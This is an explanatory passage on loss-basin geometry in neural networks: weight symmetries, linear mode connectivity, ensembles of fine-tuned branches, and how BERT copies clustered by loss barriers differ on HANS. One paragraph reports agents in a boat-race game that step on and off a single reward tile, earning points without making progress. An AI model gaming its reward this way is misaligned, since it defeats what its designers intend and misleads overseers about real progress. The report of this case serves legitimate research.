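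Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers by breaking each layer's weight matrix into parts. Each part detects one pattern in the layer's input and produces one pattern in its output, with a strength called a singular value. In the hidden layers of ten separately trained networks, the strengths were almost the same, while the patterns (the singular vectors) differed. Reordering neurons can change the patterns but not the strengths. Weight matching mainly aligns the strongest patterns, which have the most influence on what the layer computes. The many weak patterns remain unaligned, which keeps the networks far apart in weight space but has little effect on the output.

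### One reordering for a whole training run

Sharma and colleagues asked whether the reordering that aligns two finished networks also aligns them at earlier stages of training. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from separate random starts and saved both at intervals. They then aligned the final networks and applied the same reordering to every earlier version of the second one. The error barrier between versions saved at the same point was between 3% and 8% throughout training.

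They also ran the branching experiment on each of the two networks. Copies of the same network ended up with no barrier between them if they branched after about five epochs. From that point on, the reordering that aligned the two original networks also aligned their copies, although the search for that reordering had never used the copies.

This suggests that some of what early training settles is which neuron takes which role. Copies that branch late start with the same roles, so their neurons already match. Copies that branch too early could have a barrier between them because neurons in the same position have taken on different roles, which by itself would not change their answers. A barrier between early branches therefore need not mean that the order of the examples led to different functions. One way to check is to align the early branches as well and measure how much of the barrier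 goes away.

There is some evidence that aligned neurons have similar roles. Sharma and colleagues pruned one network repeatedly and recorded which connections survived. They reordered a second network's neurons to align with the first network's, kept the same connections, reset the remaining weights to earlier values and retrained. The second network matched its unpruned accuracy with only about 7% of its weights left. Without the reordering, the same selection failed at every level of pruning.

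### Symmetries beyond reordering

In some networks, a difference in neuron order can rule out even a curved path. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies networks without ReLUs, whose weight matrices are invertible, meaning that another matrix can undo each of them. The weight settings with zero loss form separate pieces, with no path of zero loss between them. Every invertible matrix has a determinant, a number that is either positive or negative. The determinant can't change sign continuously without passing through zero, where the matrix stops being invertible. But swapping two neurons flips the sign in one jump, so the right reordering can move a network into the same piece as another network.

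Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have many more symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort them into four classes:

- **Permutations.** The feed-forward layers contain ordinary neurons, which we can reorder as before.
- **Semi-permutations.** Each attention layer adds up the outputs of several attention heads, units that move information between positions in the text or image. We can reorder the heads, or split one head into two partial copies whose outputs add up to the original.
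- **Rotations and reflections.** Every layer reads from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. If we rotate this list as a vector and adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it, the function stays the same. The model's normalisation steps depend on the vector's length, which rotation does not change.
- **Invertible maps.** A head uses some of its weight matrices only as a product. We can multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, and the product does not change.

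Since a vector can be rotated by any angle, a transformer has infinitely many equivalent versions. Theus and colleagues start with the alignment found by weight matching and then refine it by training. At each step they mix the two models in nearly equal proportions, measure the mixture's loss on a batch of data, and adjust the reorderings and the rotation to lower that loss. They tested this on small six-layer models, both image classifiers and GPT-2-style language models trained on a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

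| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the image models, the barrier disappeared only when the learned alignment included a rotation. For the language models, it shrank to about a tenth of its original size. A rise of 0.41 in a language model's loss means that the probability it assigns to the correct word typically falls by about a third. These models are also tiny compared with the ones that companies deploy. Still, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a common pattern in which linear connectivity fails for the raw weights but appears once researchers account for symmetries.

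### When no alignment turns up

A barrier between two networks' raw weights is therefore no evidence that their functions differ, because networks that compute the same function can have a barrier between them too. An exact symmetry changes a network's weights but not its function, so finding one that removes the barrier, by any method, shows that the networks have equivalent versions in the same basin.

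A failed search is much harder to interpret. *Git Re-Basin* could not align networks early in training and concluded that linear connectivity emerges only as training goes on. When Sharma and colleagues applied weight matching directly to partly trained networks, it also failed before about epoch 80. But the reordering they had taken from the end of training worked at nearly every epoch, so a good alignment existed even when weight matching could not find it. They found that weight matching relies on large weights, which develop late in training. Weight matching also failed on heavily pruned networks that the reordering from the full networks could align. *Git Re-Basin* points out that there are so many possible orderings that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

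Some barriers remain under every reordering. *Git Re-Basin* constructs an example by choosing weights that SGD would not produce, and argues from it that networks can be aligned because of how we train them, not because of their architecture. It also lists trained networks that its methods could not align, including narrow networks, VGGs trained on MNIST, and ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design allows few reorderings. In these cases the search may have missed a good ordering, a different symmetry may separate the networks, or they may compute different functions. Researchers can't determine which from the barrier alone, so they have to give both networks the same inputs and compare their outputs.

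## Different functions in the same basin

Two networks can also share a basin and compute different functions. For example, aligning the neurons of two wide ResNets trained from separate starts can remove the loss barrier between them. The networks then share a basin, but their predictions still differ on exactly the same images as before.

A few lines of algebra show why a flat line between two networks puts so little constraint on their answers.

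### Two cues that always agree

Suppose every image shows one of two shapes on one of two backgrounds. Write the shape as s and the background as b, each +1 or −1, and suppose that in the training images both always equal the correct label y. The network has two weights and computes

$$f = w_s\,s + w_b\,b.$$

In training, s = b = y, so the output is $(w_s+w_b)\,y$. With squared error as the penalty, the training loss is

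$$L = (w_s + w_b - 1)^2.$$

Every point with $w_s + w_b = 1$ has zero loss. These points include (1, 0), a network that uses only the shape, and (0, 1), a network that uses only the background. Every point (1 − t, t) on the line between them also has zero loss, so the two networks share a basin in the linear, ε-convex, joint and curved senses.

On an image where the cues conflict, with s = 1 and b = −1, the output is (1 − t) − t = 1 − 2t.

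| t | Weights | Training loss | Output when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

If we take the sign of the output as the network's answer, the networks at the two ends of the line give opposite answers to every image of this kind. The answer flips at the midpoint, even though the loss is constant along the line.

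The point a training run reaches depends on where it starts. Each training example moves both weights by the same amount, because s and b are equal, so training never changes the difference between them. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and follows the shape when the cues conflict. A run that starts at (0.1, 0.5) ends at (0.3, 0.7) and follows the background. The order of the examples doesn't affect where a run ends, so copies branched from one partly trained network would end up identical. The example therefore proves only that networks in the same basin can give opposite answers. Experiments, including those with misleading cues in the next section, are needed to show whether real branches do.

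### Inputs too rare to count

Conflicts that do occur in the data, but rarely, are almost as hard to detect. Suppose inputs of a rare kind make up a share p of the distribution, and the penalty on any single input lies between 0 and some maximum C. The loss is then a weighted sum,

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{common}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{rare}}(\theta),$$

and the rise above the straight-line average splits in the same way at every point on the line. On the rare inputs, the loss is never more than C and the average of the two ends is never less than 0, so the rise is at most C. Therefore

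$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) \le (1-p)\,B_{\text{common}}(\theta_A,\theta_B) + pC.$$

The rare inputs add at most pC to the barrier, even if the two networks treat them in opposite ways and every network in between gets all of them wrong.

With the figures used earlier, one input in a million and a penalty of up to 10, that is 0.00001. Suppose a researcher estimates the loss from 10,000 test inputs whose penalties have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, which is 500 times as large. Reducing it to 0.00001 would take 2.5 billion test inputs. Using the same test inputs for every network on the line cancels some of this random error, but a random sample of 10,000 still has only about a 1% chance of containing even one of the rare inputs.

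The maximum C is an assumption, because the usual penalty for classifiers has no upper limit. The penalty stays below 10 only if the network never gives the correct label a probability below about 1 in 22,000, and a confidently wrong network can give it a lower one. But even with penalties of up to 100, the rare inputs would add at most 0.0001.

### When mixing weights mixes the answers

An obvious remedy is to collect the unusual inputs and measure the barrier on those alone. This can work, but it can also miss total disagreement. Go back to the image with s = 1 and b = −1, and say that the shape gives the correct answer. The penalty at t is (1 − 2t − 1)² = 4t². It is 0 at one end and 4 at the other, so the straight-line average is 4t, and 4t² never rises above 4t. The barrier is zero on the very images to which the two networks give opposite answers. (Frankle and colleagues' formula would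 give 4 − 2 = 2.)

The same thing happens whenever mixing two networks' weights amounts to mixing their outputs. Suppose that for every input x

$$f_{\theta(t)}(x) = (1-t)\,f_{\theta_A}(x) + t\,f_{\theta_B}(x).$$

Both squared error and the usual classification penalty are convex in the outputs, so the penalty for a mixture of two outputs is at most the same mixture of their penalties:

$$\ell\big(f_{\theta(t)}(x),y\big) \le (1-t)\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_A}(x),y\big) + t\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_B}(x),y\big).$$

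Since this holds for each input, it holds for the average over any set of inputs, and there is no barrier on any dataset. How much the two networks disagree doesn't matter. For squared error, the gap between the two sides of the inequality is exactly

$$t(1-t)\,\big(f_{\theta_A}(x)-f_{\theta_B}(x)\big)^2,$$

so the more they disagree, the further the loss dips in the middle.

Averaging weights is not the same as averaging answers in general, but for networks that share a basin it comes surprisingly close. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* compares the networks' features, meaning the outputs of all the neurons in a layer for a given input. Write the features in layer ℓ as $f^{(\ell)}$. Two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer and every t, there is some positive number c with

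$$c\,f^{(\ell)}_{\theta(t)} = (1-t)\,f^{(\ell)}_{\theta_A} + t\,f^{(\ell)}_{\theta_B}.$$

In other words, the mixed network's features point in the same direction as the mixture of the two networks' features. The experiments used several kinds of image classifier, and covered both branches from partly trained networks and separately trained networks after alignment. At t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the two sides of the equation pointed in almost the same direction in nearly all layers. The two networks' own features pointed in clearly different directions, so the match wasn't due to the networks already having the same features. The match was much worse for separately trained networks without alignment.

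*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* traces the match to two conditions. Take a layer whose weights are $W_A$ in one network and $W_B$ in the other, and which receives features $H_A$ and $H_B$. If the mixed network's incoming features are already a mixture of the two, the layer computes

$$\big((1-t)W_A + tW_B\big)\big((1-t)H_A + tH_B\big) = (1-t)W_AH_A + tW_BH_B - t(1-t)(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B).$$

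The last term is the discrepancy. It is zero if the two sets of weights have the same effect on the difference between the two sets of features, a condition called commutativity. The toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b violates this condition. Between (1, 4) and (3, 2), the product of the differences is (4 − 2)(1 − 3) = −4, and subtracting a quarter of that adds 1. The midpoint therefore multiplies the input by 6, while averaging the two networks' outputs would multiply it by 5.

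The layer's ReLU neurons must then preserve the mixture, which they do if each neuron's weighted input has the same sign in both networks. For example, averaging 3 and 1 gives 2 whether it is done before or after the ReLU, but averaging 3 and −1 gives 1 if done before and 1.5 if done after. When both conditions hold in every layer, the argument applies layer by layer from the input, which is the same for both networks, to the output.

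In trained networks, both conditions hold only approximately. The errors build up from layer to layer, which is why the definition needs the factor c, although c is usually close to 1. If c differs from 1 in the output layer, the mixed network ranks the labels in the same order as the averaged outputs, but with different confidence, so the inequality for the loss no longer strictly follows.

A weaker result holds for classification error. If both networks give the correct label their highest score, so does any mixture of their scores. The mixed network can therefore misclassify only images that at least one of the two misclassifies. If each has an error rate of at most ε, the mixed network's error rate is at most 2ε. For two networks with 8% error, that allows up to 16% error on the line between them, far above the tolerance in the branching experiment.

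The measurements also come mainly from image classifiers and ordinary test images. Outputs may not mix in the same way on unfamiliar inputs, so two networks with no barrier between them on the test set could have one on those inputs. Still, the measurements show that real networks come close to the situation in which the loss can stay flat along the line between two networks that disagree strongly.

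### How often networks disagree

Two networks that each classify 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly can disagree on anything from none of the images to 20% of them. If accuracy is a, there are K categories and the networks' predictions are unrelated apart from being right equally often, the expected share of disagreements is

$$2a(1-a) + (1-a)^2\,\frac{K-2}{K-1},$$

which for a = 0.9 and K = 10 is about 19%. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, derived this as an upper reference line for their measurements. (Fort's branching experiment of 2020 had other co-authors.) Even networks from separate random starts disagreed less than this.

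The researchers saved versions of a network at intervals during one training run and counted the test images that any two versions labelled differently. They did the same for finished networks trained from separate starts. Versions from one run gave largely similar answers, while networks from separate starts gave clearly different ones. The researchers also made variants of a finished network, for instance by moving its weights in a random direction or switching off some of its neurons. Some variants gave different answers, but for the same amount of difference they were less accurate than networks from separate starts. This gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

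To see what happens on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10's ten categories of animals and vehicles. None of the categories fits these pictures, but the networks still assign a probability to each one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much these probabilities differ between networks, and is zero if they are identical. It was 0.384 for networks from separate runs and 0.153 for versions from a single run, which is about 60% lower but still not zero. Versions from one run don't necessarily share a basin, so this is only a rough comparison of one basin with several.

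Fort and colleagues also tracked predictions along a curved path of low loss between two separately trained networks. They built the path by taking points on the straight line between the networks and training each one until its loss was low. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but networks partway along made different predictions from those at the ends. Garipov and colleagues had already found that networks on such curves differ enough to be worth combining. Both studies used curved paths, so their evidence is about connected regions of low loss, not basins in the linear sense.

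Runs that started with the same weights but saw the training examples in different orders also ended with different predictions, though different starting weights had a larger effect. A high learning rate increased the effect of the order. Runs with the same starting weights and the same order gave identical predictions on Google's TPU chips, but not on graphics processors.

### Ensembles from one basin

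Branches from one partly trained network are a more direct test. Lion and colleagues measured the gain from averaging such branches' predictions. If five networks gave identical predictions, their average would be no better than any one of them, so the gain reflects how much their errors differ.

They branched ResNet-20 after 10 of 110 epochs on CIFAR-10, 40 of 190 on CIFAR-100 and 30 of 130 on Tiny ImageNet. This was late enough that random mixtures of the branches' weights worked about as well as the branches themselves. For comparison, they trained five networks from separate starts and saved five snapshots of a single network as they kept training it at a constant learning rate. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The distilled branches are explained below.

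| Predictions from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch (average) | 93.15 | 73.53 | 55.80 |
| Five snapshots of one run | 94.00 | 74.95 | 58.36 |
| Five branches | 94.17 | 75.92 | 59.83 |
| Five distilled branches | 94.46 | 77.56 | 62.61 |
| Five separate starts | 94.43 | 78.15 | 62.85 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging five branches raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.4 for networks trained from separate starts, which were individually about as accurate as the branches. The corresponding gains were 2.4 and 4.7 points on CIFAR-100, and 4.0 and 7.5 on Tiny ImageNet. So the branches made different mistakes, but on the two harder datasets averaging them helped about half as much as averaging networks from separate starts.

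When Lion and colleagues varied the branching point on CIFAR-100, they found that later branching made the branches better connected and their predictions more alike. They then asked whether this trade-off is a limit on what one basin contains or on what ordinary training finds there. To find out, they used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). They trained five teachers from separate starts. Each student began from the same partly trained version of the first teacher and learned from a different one of the others. Its penalty on an image x with correct label y was

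$$(1-\beta)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\theta}(x)\big) - \beta\,\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x).$$

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature τ, set to 3, evens out both sets of probabilities so that the teacher's less favoured labels count for more. The second term is the ordinary penalty. With β = 1, the teacher has no influence and the students are ordinary branches. The distilled branches in the table used β = 0.2.

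The distilled students came close to the accuracy of the networks from separate starts, and matched it on CIFAR-10. They also stayed connected, as random mixtures of their weights were at most 1.4 points less accurate than the students. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the distilled ensemble was about as robust as one from separate starts. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains networks diverse enough to rival an ensemble from several basins, but that ordinary training has trouble finding them without outside help.

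The accuracies support the first half of this less firmly than they seem to. Distillation also improved the individual students, from 73.5% to 75.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 55.8% to 58.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Averaging them added 2.2 and 3.9 points, slightly less than it did for ordinary branches, so as far as these numbers show, the ensembles were better because their members were better. Lion and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and also distilled networks from separate starts. Those networks improved individually by about as much, but their ensembles hardly did, reaching 78.4% compared with 78.2% on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the students did get something from the other basins that they would otherwise have lacked. Finding out whether each student also picked up its own teacher's characteristic mistakes would require comparing their answers image by image.

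Distillation helped less with vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. It closed a third to two thirds of the gap between ordinary branches and separate starts, compared with about three quarters or more for ResNet-20. On CIFAR-100, for example, the ensembles reached 57.8% with ordinary branches, 58.7% with distilled branches and 59.9% with separate starts.

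### A walk through networks with the same outputs

Ordinary training visits only a few of the networks in a low-loss region. In September 2026, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, introduced a way to search the region deliberately. They start from a trained network $\theta_0$ and define a loss that measures how far another network's outputs have moved from its own:

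$$M(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

This is zero at $\theta_0$, and for a small change δ in the weights it is about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply M curves in each direction. Where the curvature is close to zero, one can change the weights with almost no effect on the outputs. The search repeats a few steps:

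1. Find directions in which M is nearly flat.
2. Take a small step in one of them.
3. Take several ordinary gradient steps on M, to undo most of the small change in the outputs.
4. Recompute the flat directions from time to time, because they change along the way.

The step can go in a random flat direction or in the one that most increases a chosen quantity, such as how much the new network's internal activity differs from the original's.

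One of their test cases is a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. It has 64 neurons and 4,611 weights, and is trained to remember three bits. Each of three input channels occasionally carries a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the value of the latest pulse. In the trained network, each of the eight possible memories corresponds to a fixed point, an internal state that stays the same as long as no pulse arrives. About 96% of the directions around such a network were flat by the threshold used for the undirected walks.

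After an undirected walk, the network still did the task, but the fixed points were gone. Its state kept drifting between pulses, mostly in directions that the outputs don't depend on, while remaining in the right one of eight separate regions. Two other walks aimed to change the geometry of the internal activity or the way it develops over time. All the endpoints were still at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs. Huang and colleagues then tested them under conditions that training had not included:

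| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker pulses | The undirected and time-steered endpoints failed before the original |
| Stronger pulses | Only the undirected endpoint got worse |
| Long stretches without pulses | The time-steered endpoint lost accuracy first |
| Disturbances to the internal state | The geometry-steered endpoint recovered less well |

Networks that gave nearly the same answers on the training distribution thus had different weaknesses outside it. After 8,000 more steps of SGD, each steered endpoint had moved only a little and kept the property its walk had produced.

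The walk changes direction, so it shows only that a winding path of low loss connects the original network to each endpoint. The straight line between them could still have a barrier. Huang and colleagues were also looking for unusual networks, whereas ordinary training runs from separate starts all ended up with internal activity close to the original's. The endpoints therefore show that the region contains unusual networks, but provide little evidence of how often SGD would reach them.

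M requires far more than a constant loss, because it fixes the whole output for every input in a sample. Huang and colleagues tested the difference on a vision transformer with 22 million weights, using 512 labelled ImageNet photographs and steering each walk away from the original network's internal activity. When they held the outputs fixed, more than 99% of the photographs kept their predicted label. When they held only the average loss on these photographs fixed, 17% to 21% of the predicted labels changed, depending on how far the internal activity had moved. The labels could change because a worse answer on one photograph can offset a better answer on another. But the network also became less accurate on new photographs, so part of this change was damage that a larger sample would have revealed.

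The difference can be more striking in agents that learn from rewards. In a game called boat race, an agent earns points each time it enters a marked tile in the clockwise direction, but the designers want it to make progress around the track. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on actual progress, and all ten went around the track. They then ran ten searches for agents that would score about the same number of points while acting as differently as possible. Three of the searches ended with agents that stepped on and off a single tile, earning about as many points without making progress around the track.

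### Why networks in one basin still tend to agree

Networks that share a basin usually agree more than networks from separate runs. Lion and colleagues found that branches gained less from averaging than separate starts did, and Fort's measurements from 2019 and 2020 also support this pattern. The main exception is Frankle and colleagues' count of images that the copies labelled differently, which stayed about the same no matter when the copies branched.

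There are signs of similarity inside the networks too. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* reports that, when two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity, feeding the features from one's early layers into the other's later layers gives a working classifier. Huang and colleagues changed a vision transformer's weights while holding its outputs fixed on 512 photographs, and much of its behaviour on other images stayed the same. The weights changed by only 1.3%, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than a percentage point, and the resulting networks got largely the same images right and wrong as the original, even on drawings and sketches. They agreed with the original about as well as networks that had repeated the last stage of its training with a different random seed, and often better.

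It is less clear that the basin causes the agreement. Branches share a basin, but they also share the first part of their training and whatever features the network had learned by then. Aligned networks share a basin without sharing any training, and moving them into the same basin doesn't increase their agreement. The branches' shared early training is therefore a more likely explanation for their similarity than their shared basin, although the experiments above don't separate the two for branches.

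The agreement researchers report is also an average, so opposite answers to rare inputs barely affect it. Finding such differences requires test inputs chosen to reveal them, like the conflicting images in the shape-and-background example.

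## When the basin predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

HANS, the set of sentence pairs designed to make shortcuts fail, is a test of this kind. Results on HANS are the best evidence so far that networks in different basins also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

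On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 72%, based on the formula for expected disagreement in the previous section.

HANS contains pairs on which three shortcuts give the wrong answer:

- **Lexical overlap** accepts any second sentence built from words in the first. It wrongly concludes from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.
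- **Subsequence** accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence. From "The doctor near the actor danced" it concludes that the actor danced.
- **Constituent** accepts any complete grammatical part of the first sentence. From "If the artist slept, the actor ran" it concludes that the artist slept.

HANS has only two answers, entailed or not entailed, so random guessing gets 50% right. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 copies on pairs where each shortcut fails, with the lexical overlap pairs also broken down by type.

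| Pairs on which the shortcut fails | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Lexical overlap: relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Lexical overlap: two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
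| Subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| Constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% |

One copy wrongly classified every pair like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" as entailment, while another got two thirds of these pairs right. The averages are below 50% because a model that uses lexical overlap as a shortcut does worse on such pairs than one that guesses. On pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%.

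McCoy and colleagues did not examine the loss surface, but they suggested that it has many equally attractive minima, and that the starting weights and the order of the examples determine more or less arbitrarily which one a model reaches.

### Sorting the copies by barriers

Juneja and colleagues took the same 100 copies and measured the loss at steps of a tenth along the line between each pair, using 512 random MNLI sentence pairs. From these losses they calculated each pair's convexity gap. They then clustered the copies by convexity gap, without using HANS results, and got a group of 88 and a group of 12.

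On the lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, the larger group averaged 30.1%. The smaller group averaged 9.6%, and the best of its 12 copies scored about 16%. The smaller group tended to do better on the constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that copies in the larger group follow sentence structure, and so wrongly apply shortcuts that depend on it, while those in the smaller group treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

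These descriptions are only approximate. A model that strictly applied the lexical overlap shortcut would also fail the constituent pairs, because the first sentence in those pairs also contains every word of the second. But the reversal is evidence against a simpler explanation that the smaller group just contains worse models.

Neuron order probably doesn't explain the barriers either. Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment method from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, and it didn't reorder any neurons. Copies fine-tuned from one set of pretrained weights may keep their neurons in the same roles, though the method could have missed a better ordering.

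Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where in the networks the difference lies. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 copies on lexical overlap and attached the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. When they joined the copies in the first three quarters of the network, the combined model did about as well on MNLI as the original copies. When they joined them later, pairs from the same group still worked, but mixed pairs lost accuracy. The two kinds of copy therefore seem to process sentences similarly until the last few layers. The study reused McCoy's copies, so it isn't an independent replication, but it found the difference using only MNLI sentences.

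Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and 48 copies on CoLA, where it judges whether English sentences are acceptable. They tested the QQP copies on PAWS, which uses questions whose words have been swapped around, often changing the meaning. They tested the CoLA copies on sentences from different linguistics papers. For CoLA there were almost no barriers, except between one copy and all the others.

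| Test | Larger group | Smaller group | Standard deviation in larger group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| QQP (familiar) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| PAWS | 43.6 | 42.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| CoLA (familiar) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| CoLA (unfamiliar) | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.015 | −2.6 |

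(The QQP and PAWS scores are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed duplicates and false alarms. The CoLA scores are correlations with the correct answers, where 1 is perfect.)

The single CoLA outlier did better than the average of the other 47 networks on unfamiliar sentences, but no better on familiar ones. We would expect this if basins reflected behaviour on unfamiliar inputs in particular, but the evidence comes from only one network.

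### What the clusters leave unexplained

For MNLI and QQP, the groups also differ on familiar data, and by more than on unfamiliar data relative to the spread within the larger group. Juneja and colleagues also point to how far the best of the 12 copies fell below the larger group's average. The gap was 1.3 standard deviations on HANS and 1.0 on MNLI, so the unfamiliar test separates the groups slightly more cleanly. But for QQP, the same comparison gives 0.6 standard deviations on PAWS and 5.0 on familiar questions. The groups' average scores on PAWS are only 1.2 points apart, and Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS may not capture the real difference between them.

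They also measured the scores on familiar inputs and the barriers on the same validation data, which could make the two look more closely related than they are. The link with HANS doesn't depend on this choice, since it was also strong when they computed the convexity gaps from the training examples.

Behaviour varies a great deal within a group. The copy that got 55% of the lexical overlap pairs right belongs to the larger group, whose scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. From the averages and standard deviations in the table, we calculate that group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in HANS scores. The variance between the groups is 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5² ≈ 44, out of a total of about 152.

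A graded measure predicts behaviour better than group membership alone. Juneja and colleagues compared each copy's distances from the centres of the two groups, and found that members of the larger group near the boundary behaved a little more like the smaller group. Even when they halved the number of test pairs, this measure's correlation with HANS scores had a magnitude of 0.65, which is about 42% of the variance. The basin is informative, but knowing only which group a copy was in would still give a poor prediction of its HANS score.

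The connection looks weaker in two further experiments. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did better than BERT's on lexical overlap and had barriers about as large, yet they didn't form clear clusters. Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining may eliminate such simple groups. If so, it does this without removing barriers. In *The Butterfly Effect*, fine-tuning OLMo-1B, a small language model, from later pretraining checkpoints led to higher barriers than fine-tuning from earlier ones.

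In the other experiment, Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier on top of BERT by itself before fine-tuning the whole network. The convexity gaps shrank and the clusters almost disappeared, but the distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly. Separate basins therefore don't seem necessary for much of the variation in HANS scores.

### Runs that stay in their cluster

To see whether copies in the smaller group simply needed more training, Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre as training went on, but some copies in the smaller group started near the boundary and drifted towards the larger group. Juneja and colleagues conclude that basins trap some runs, and that measurements early in fine-tuning could predict which shortcut a finished model will follow.

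Of the BERT results, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that early training settles behaviour. But the copies' positions came from barriers on familiar questions, and the groups differ by only 1.2 points on the unfamiliar test for this task. It is also not a branching experiment, because each run continued only once from each stage, with one order of examples. Finding out whether a central copy was committed would require restarting it many times from the same point with different orders of examples and testing all the results on PAWS.

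### Planted cues

A ready-made test like HANS can reveal only the shortcuts its designers thought of. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) planted the shortcuts themselves so that they could remove or change them.

They define a mechanism by what a network ignores. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D_{i\to\alpha}$ the same dataset with feature i, such as the background, set to the value α. A network is invariant to feature i if randomly chosen values of α leave its average loss unchanged:

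$$L(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta; D_{i\to\alpha})\big].$$

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same features from a given list. In the shape-and-background example, the network with weights (1, 0) ignores the background and the one with weights (0, 1) ignores the shape, so they are mechanistically dissimilar.

Two networks can count as the same under this definition without computing the same function. For example, both can ignore backgrounds and depend on shapes but give different outputs for a particular shape. The definition also depends on which features are listed, since two networks that match on every listed feature may differ on one that was left out.

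Lubana and colleagues added cues to three sets of images. In CIFAR-10, they placed a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position indicated the label. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gave the first digit of the label's number and its position gave the second. In a set called Dominoes, they attached a Fashion-MNIST picture of clothing to each CIFAR-10 image, with a fixed type of clothing for each category. They could then test a network on images with no cue, the correct cue or a random cue, or on images that kept the cue but had the rest replaced. Networks learn such simple cues readily, and those trained on cued images came to rely on them.

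They compared networks trained with the cue to networks trained without it. Both kinds had low loss on cued images, but there was a loss barrier on the straight line between them, even after the networks were aligned by activation matching. A curved path with one trained bend avoided the barrier. Networks along the curve did well on the images used to find it, but responded differently from one another when the cue or the image changed. Juneja and colleagues found something similar with BERT. They used a curve of nearly constant MNLI loss to connect a copy that did well on HANS to one that did badly, and the loss on HANS peaked along the way. So networks with different mechanisms can share a basin if curved paths count as connections, which means any link between basins and mechanisms has to be about straight paths.

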